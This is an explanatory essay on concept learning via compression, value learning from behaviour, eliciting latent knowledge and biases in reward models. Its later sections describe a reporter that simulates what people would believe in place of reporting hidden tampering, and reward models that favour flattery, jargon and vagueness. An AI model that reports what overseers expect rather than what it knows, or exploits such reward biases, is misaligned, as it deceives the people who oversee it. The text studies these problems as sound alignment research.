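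A good filing system does not always exist. Take two fair coin tosses and a third bit that records whether they match. Any two of these bits are independent, so there is no information to put in a notebook shared by the pair, but all three together contain only two bits of information. No system can answer every question by reading the minimum. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a different problem, using a random string in which 70% of the bits are 1s. Ideally, a shared notebook would record the 70% and each observation would have its own notebook. Because no notebook can hold less than one bit, 1,000 observations would take at least 1,000 bits, while a good compressor needs about 881. Grouping observations saves space, but answering a question about one of them then requires reading more. The post mentions a possible fix, in which the shared notebook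 supplies probabilities for scoring the others.

In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) proposes looser conditions that still imply a form of agreement. A latent must be recoverable from any large enough share of the observations it affects, but need not be recoverable from each one alone. In his example, the latents are the unknown biases of dice. Each observation is the sum of rolls of two dice, and each die is used in many observations. He calls for less artificial examples and describes an obstacle in ordinary scenes. The rough shape of a tree should be recoverable without looking at one particular branch. This works if trees are much larger than branches, but many scenes have detail at every scale in between. For a random walk, two good systems may not match concept by concept, because each latent in one corresponds to a few in the other.

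Kirchner computed condensation scores for features of trained networks, including GPT-2 small, an early language model. Some features came from a sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's activity using a few directions out of many. Others came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, or were random directions. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the autoencoder came 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also did best on the openings of children's stories, where its top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a".

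Principal components performed best when the shared concept was a choice among 50 words, because the autoencoder used up its features on single words. On random passages of web text, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. Kirchner did not test the agreement theorem, so the scores compare ways of extracting features but do not show that good extractions converge on the same concepts.

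### Structure that appears when parts combine

*Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* returns to the minimal sufficient statistic, but applies it to the parts of a string as well as the whole. If x consists of the parts a and b, and m is the simplest best model of each, the new structure in the whole is

C(a, b → x) = K(m_x | m_a, m_b),

the number of bits needed to describe the model of the whole when the models of the parts are available. Two copies of the same kind of data add almost nothing, and neither do two unrelated programs side by side. A function that occurs once in each of two programs may add a lot, because it becomes worth defining only when the programs are combined.

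In the running example, combining two halves of 500 observations gives a C of about zero, because each half already justifies the alternation law. If each part has only 50 observations, the law would save about 36 bits in each but add 50, so neither part's model includes it. In the combined 100 observations it saves about 71 bits, and C is about 50. The measure therefore detects the law at the scale where it first saves more bits than it adds, which is where natural latents over the small parts would miss it. Similarly, a model of one photograph of a cat may include edges and textures, but a concept of cats saves more bits than it adds only when there are many photographs.

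To get numbers they could compute, the researchers used grammars, which are lists of replacement rules that may refer to one another. They then bred strings of 128 symbols for high scores at five scales. These strings had shorter grammars with more levels of nesting than strings bred only for complex models. This shows that the score rewards hierarchy, but not that it finds the concepts in natural data. A grammar of this kind cannot act as an interpreter, which avoids the failure of modular induction but also means that it misses most regularities.

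The main gap is how to choose the parts. The experiments repeatedly cut each string in half, and a cut through the middle of a cat would be as valid as one around it. The researchers conjecture that an object's natural division is the one with the largest total of new structure, but leave the question open.

### Concepts that several models share

The algorithmic Markov condition describes the best order in which to compress several strings. If x1 helps to describe x2 and x3, and these two help to describe x4, then

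K(x1, x2, x3, x4) ≈ K(x1) + K(x2 | x1) + K(x3 | x1) + K(x4 | x2, x3).

This condition generalizes from strings to entire world models. Suppose two agents use the same function h to turn what they see into beliefs about strawberries, then use those beliefs in different ways, g1 and g2. If the shortest description of both agents consists of h, g1 and g2, then h is a candidate for a shared concept. If h takes 300 bits and g1 and g2 take 200 each, describing the agents together takes 700 bits, compared with 1,000 for describing them separately.

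The condition concerns only which outputs the agents produce from which inputs, so it does not require access to their internal workings. It also does not require dividing the world into variables beforehand. A concept such as a strawberry should survive when a learner adopts a new theory of physics, so one could look for what many plausible theories share. But the shared function could equally be an arithmetic routine or an interpreter, which most theories could also use. For now the condition is only a definition, with no method for finding h and no proof that people would recognize it.

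### What remains without the noise

The hope behind all these approaches is that discarding the noise will leave concepts people would recognize. A counterexample came up in a discussion of Ruthenis's program. One participant asked why the program measures the complexity of the world's history by K instead of the minimal sufficient statistic, which leaves out noise. Ruthenis found the substitution acceptable and asked whether it would change any conclusions. The reply was that it could change them a great deal. If the world started in a random state and follows simple laws, the minimal model contains only the laws. Everything particular about dogs, diamonds and planets comes from the random starting state, so it counts as noise.

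A limit on computing power brings some of these objects back, as it did with the gliders in the Game of Life. Having multiple parts also helps, because a fact that is noise in the history of the whole world may be the same in a thousand specks of one crystal. But neither selects patterns by whether people have a word for them. A scratch on a camera lens appears in every photograph the camera takes, so it is more redundant than any dog in those photographs. The phrase "once upon a time" is a real regularity in stories, but it is hardly a concept of something in the world.

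The choice of observations matters as much. If glass imitations and diamonds look the same in photographs, no latent variable over the photographs can distinguish them, and the learner needs other evidence, such as a hardness test. Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) explains that natural latents and condensation both derive shared concepts from prior agreement on a few given variables, such as instrument readings. The review of the shortest-program version adds that people also draw categories around features that matter to them. A jeweler may care whether a diamond grew in the ground or in a laboratory, even if the two have the same lattice. Description length does not determine whether that difference deserves its own concept.

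## Can the split help a learner find what people value, and not just what they say?

If people's values determine which differences matter, a learner could try to infer those values from what people choose and say, a task called value learning. Choices, labels and statements reflect mistakes and chance as well as values, and the split between structure and noise removes only the effects of chance.

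### Regular mistakes and rare exceptions

Suppose a hospital panel rules on 10,000 requests to see patients' records. Its standard is that the patient must have consented. But the panel approves 400 requests without consent because a senior doctor made them, and its members would admit this was a mistake if someone pointed it out. In two other cases, it rightly approves disclosure without consent to warn someone a patient has threatened.

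The consent rule alone leaves 402 approvals unexplained, and locating them among the 10,000 requests takes about 2,430 bits. Adding a clause about senior doctors might take 30 bits and would remove about 2,400. Locating the two warnings then takes 26 bits, while a clause about threats might take 40, so minimum description length leaves the warnings as noise. The chosen model defers to senior doctors and would refuse to warn the next person in danger.

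More data would help the learner capture the warnings but would not remove the mistake. With 100,000 requests and 20 warnings, locating the warnings would take about 271 bits, so the clause about threats would be worth adding. The clause about senior doctors would stay, because any learner rewarded for predicting the panel has to learn it. A steeper penalty on model bits wouldn't help either, because the learner would drop the exception before the mistake, as with the dog photographs.

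The learner therefore needs a further division, within the structure, between what the panel values and how it goes wrong.

### Dividing behavior into goals and ways of choosing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a preference for simplicity does not supply this division. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a number to every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behavior. R represents what the person values, and p contains all the person's rationality and biases. If π is the full list of what the person does in each situation, a pair fits when

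p(R) = π.

The learner in their argument already knows π exactly, so chance and a shortage of data don't add to the difficulty. Even so, every reward function fits π when paired with a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. The table gives five planner-reward pairs that fit the hospital panel equally well.

| What the panel values | How the panel chooses |
|---|---|
| Consent, except to prevent serious harm | Pursues its goal but gives way to senior doctors |
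| Nothing | Follows a fixed list of its actual decisions |
| Doing exactly what it does | Pursues its goal perfectly |
| Not doing what it does | Always picks the worst action for its goal |
| The opposite of the values in the first row | As in the first row, but for the opposite of its goal |

The first pair is the intended one. The next three are degenerate because they fit any behavior and contain no information about mistakes. They are short because a program for any pair that fits needs only a few more bits to apply the planner to the reward function, which gives π, and a few further bits to turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. For example, the perfect planner is paired with a reward of 1 for the action that π lists and 0 for every other action.

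Suppose the shortest program for the panel's behavior takes 500 bits, and each of these steps takes at most 20. Any pair that fits the behavior must then take at least 480 bits, because adding a step of at most 20 bits turns it into a program for the behavior. Each degenerate pair takes at most 520 bits, so it is at most 40 bits longer than the shortest pair that fits. This 40-bit limit holds however complex the panel's behavior is.

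The last pair in the table reverses the sign of the reward function and has the planner undo the reversal. The two reversals add only a few bits, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person's values from their opposite. A machine that acted on the reversed values would do what the panel most wants to avoid.

The degenerate pairs resemble the extremes that Bloem and colleagues found for sophistication. In the pair with the fixed list, all the information about the behavior is in the planner, while in the pair with the perfect planner, it is all in the reward function.

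### Could the intended pair still be the simplest?

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as any pair can be. They also conjecture that the intended pair is longer, but give only informal arguments for this. One is that an intended pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. To separate values from mistakes, a pair has to specify how much of each price was a mistake. Behavior alone isn't enough to determine this, and cultures differ in what they count as irrational.

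But a complicated pair can be the shortest way to produce complicated behavior. If people pursue goals by biased methods, a program that simulates this process might be the shortest program that produces their behavior. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they have to build on that program. In the example, the intended pair could be up to 40 bits shorter than they are, and the proof doesn't exclude this.

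Such a lead would be fragile, because it comes from the few bits needed to convert one pair into another, and a different programming language could put the other pair ahead. The lead over the reversed values would be even smaller. If the two changes of sign took 4 bits, a Bayesian learner would give the reversed values a sixteenth of the weight it gives the panel's values.

All the pairs give the same predictions, so none of this matters for predicting the panel. The division matters once a machine has to do better than the panel, by pursuing the panel's goals without making its mistakes.

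### Assumptions about rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, assumptions about values or rationality that can't be learned from observation. The most common is noisy rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value, so people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists and machine learning researchers separately arrived at essentially the same formula.

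Inferring what people value from their behavior can work well in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommending routes based on these preferences improved route quality by 16–24%.

However, noisy rationality gives the wrong answer for the hospital panel. It allows for occasional mistakes, but not for a serious mistake that people make every time. Since the panel always approves senior doctors' requests, the learner would conclude that the panel values seniority.

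If the learner knows about a person's bias, the bias can even help it infer what the person values. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person decides whether to go near a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the learner learns nothing about the rewards from the choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can tell which one that is.

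Learning the biases from data instead of assuming them has had mixed results. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), researchers trained a system to learn a person's planning method along with their goals. This could work better than assuming the wrong method, but the system had to use an approximate planner instead of an exact one, which lost far more accuracy than learning the biases gained.

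How much a learner can infer about people's values also depends on how much it assumes about their behavior. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that their average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero, it can infer the preferred action in each situation but nothing general about how the other actions compare. If it assumes noisy rationality, it can bound the error in its estimate of the whole reward function. The paper notes that this stronger assumption is unrealistic, because a perfectly noisy-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action.

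### Evidence beyond observed choices

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a limit on what records of past behavior can show. Suppose two possible worlds produce exactly the same records, but a person prefers action A in one and action B in the other. A procedure that sees only the records has the same probability of choosing A in both worlds, and the same probability of choosing B. These two probabilities add up to at most 1, so in at least one of the worlds the procedure is right no more than half the time, even with longer records of the same kind.

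The limit doesn't apply if the learner can get reliable statements of preference or can intervene. One could ask the panel whether it would have approved a request if a junior doctor had made it, or remove the doctors' names from the requests and see what changes. If the approvals without consent stop, they depended on rank. The experiment doesn't show whether rank ought to count.

Asking people what they value helps only if their answers are more reliable than their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that what people say is part of their behavior, so trusting it is another assumption. That assumption may well be a good one, but people also misjudge their own motives, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change what people say they value. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) studies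 whether one can influence people to express their preferences in the way the learner's model assumes.

Looking inside the brain would narrow the options further, because a fixed list of decisions and a process that weighs goals are different mechanisms. A researcher would still have to decide which parts of the mechanism count as values, perhaps by assuming that values change more slowly than beliefs. People seem to rely on many such shared assumptions when they judge one another, which would explain why they often agree about who is being irrational.

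### Reporting what a model knows

A related problem arises even for plain facts. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false picture. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, but the picture doesn't reveal it.

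The owners therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. It can use the predictor's internal activity, and people supply the correct answers in cases they fully understand. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

- A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

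They disagree only when people can't notice the tampering, which is when the owners most need the truth. If the people who supply the training answers make predictable mistakes, the simulator also fits those answers better, because it reproduces the mistakes.

A penalty on length may not favor the translator if the predictor represents the world very differently from humans. The translator has to find each human concept in the predictor, which is the task of ontology identification, and it gets longer as that difference grows. The simulator is long because it needs a whole model of human beliefs and reasoning, but its length doesn't depend on how the predictor represents the world.

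Suppose the simulator takes a million bits. If the translator has to find 300 concepts at 1,000 bits each, it takes 300,000 bits and is shorter. If the predictor represents the world as fields and particles, and each concept takes 10,000 bits to find, the translator takes 3 million bits and is longer. Human mistakes can also reverse the result. If 2% of the training answers are wrong in ways that the simulator predicts, the translator needs about 0.14 extra bits per answer to encode them. In the easier case, those extra bits would cancel its 700,000-bit advantage after about 5 million answers.

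Christiano and colleagues consider a penalty on computing time more promising. A simulator has to compute what a person would believe, while a translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor is enormous, looking up the answer in it can take longer than simulating a person.

Another suggestion is to check answers against one another. Suppose some type of action gives tampering a 49% probability, but people don't know this. The diamond then often looks safe, and a simulator explains this as a person would, by either tampering or a successful defense. In a worked example, it gives each explanation a probability of about 25%, but both together only 0.5%. If the two were independent, the figure would be about 6%. A translator would report no such link between them. This check could expose a simple simulator, though a more elaborate one could adjust its answers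 to pass.

Later proposals had similar problems. One would reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a translator's answers vary that way. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a simulator's answers also vary with that state, because the simulator uses it as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible.

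*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a language model to respond to evaluators of varying quality, then has it respond as if to an ideal one when in use. This is meant to draw out knowledge that ordinary evaluators can't check. But no ideal evaluator appears in training, so the result depends on how the model generalizes. It might respond as if to an evaluator who knows the truth, or only as if to a more attentive person who would still miss the tampering.

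### What reward models learn from annotators

Companies that train language models already use a form of value learning. Annotators compare two responses to the same request, and a network called a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The scores then guide the language model's training. The usual formula for the probability that an annotator prefers response 1, with score s1, to response 2, with score s2, is

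1 / (1 + e^(s2 − s1)).

This is noisy rationality for two options, so the model treats any regular preference among the annotators as part of what they value.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how reward models respond to five superficial features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model write two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, with the versions differing mainly in that feature. Three people compared each pair, and the majority view counted as the human preference.

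The four reward models had all learned from the same large collection of comparisons. On average, their preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with 50% for random choice. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% for list formatting, because people liked lists too. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with the models' preference.

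The training data partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one response used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the rate was 54.4%. If nothing else distinguished the responses, the formula would turn these rates into bonuses of 0.64 points for a list and 0.18 for jargon.

These tendencies need not be mistakes by the annotators. Jargon may have been more common in answers by people or models that knew the subject. A reward model that uses jargon as a sign of quality has then learned a real regularity in the labels, but that regularity fails when someone adds jargon to an answer without improving it. The comparison is also somewhat rough, since it relies on three judgments per pair from people who may differ from the original annotators.

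Further training on pairs with the exaggerated version marked as worse reduced the average conflict from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often models and people favored the exaggerated versions fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. This correction worked because the researchers already knew which features shouldn't count. That knowledge is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

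Plain labeling errors also seem common. *PORT* (2026) cites estimates that 20–40% of the comparisons in widely used datasets are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that reward models tend to memorize erroneous patterns and that later training amplifies them. It also notes that errors are unevenly spread, because complex or ambiguous requests produce more disagreement. Errors that depend on the request are partly predictable, so a learner can save bits by modeling them.

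*PORT* mentions one of several proposed remedies, which uses an existing reward model to score the responses in each comparison and drops comparisons where the preferred response doesn't score sufficiently higher. This should remove many careless labels, but it would probably also remove correct labels for unusual cases, such as the hospital's two warnings, and keep the mistakes that the existing model shares.

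### Learning a concept from a teacher who makes mistakes

People seem able to learn a concept without copying their teacher's errors. A child whose parent mistakes certain wolves for dogs can later notice the mistake. The child treats "Is this a dog?" and "Would my parent call this a dog?" as different questions, even though the parent's answers were the only examples.

One explanation is that a concept comes with rules and uses as well as examples. Someone who knows what a chair is can ask whether people could sit on an object, and the answer is evidence about whether it is a chair, whatever the teacher calls it. Mathematicians worked successfully with integrals for about two centuries before anyone defined them rigorously, because the properties they relied on were enough to identify the right concept. Rules can also separate a concept from the test used to teach it. For example, someone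 who learned about truth only from examples of proofs could use the rule that exactly one of a mathematical statement and its negation is true. Since a system of proof may prove neither, they could discover that being true differs from being provable.

The same could work for the hospital panel. Suppose its members accept that a patient's right to privacy doesn't depend on the rank of the person asking. A learner that treats this as a rule about acceptable disclosure can reject the clause about senior doctors, even though the clause saves 2,400 bits. Rare exceptions also become easier to learn. If the learner already uses a concept of preventing serious harm for fires, medicines and traffic, it might refer to that concept in 15 bits instead of spelling out a new clause in 40. Two warnings would then be enough to learn the exception, because locating them takes 26 bits.

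Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies here, because the rules are normative assumptions. A learner that gets its rules by predicting which ones the panel would endorse is again predicting its teacher, and panels can endorse bad rules. The rules may still be a better source than the individual decisions, since people can discuss them and test them against many cases. Children also start with much in common with their teachers, including similar brains and many of the same purposes. It isn't known how much of this a machine would need to arrive at the same concept.
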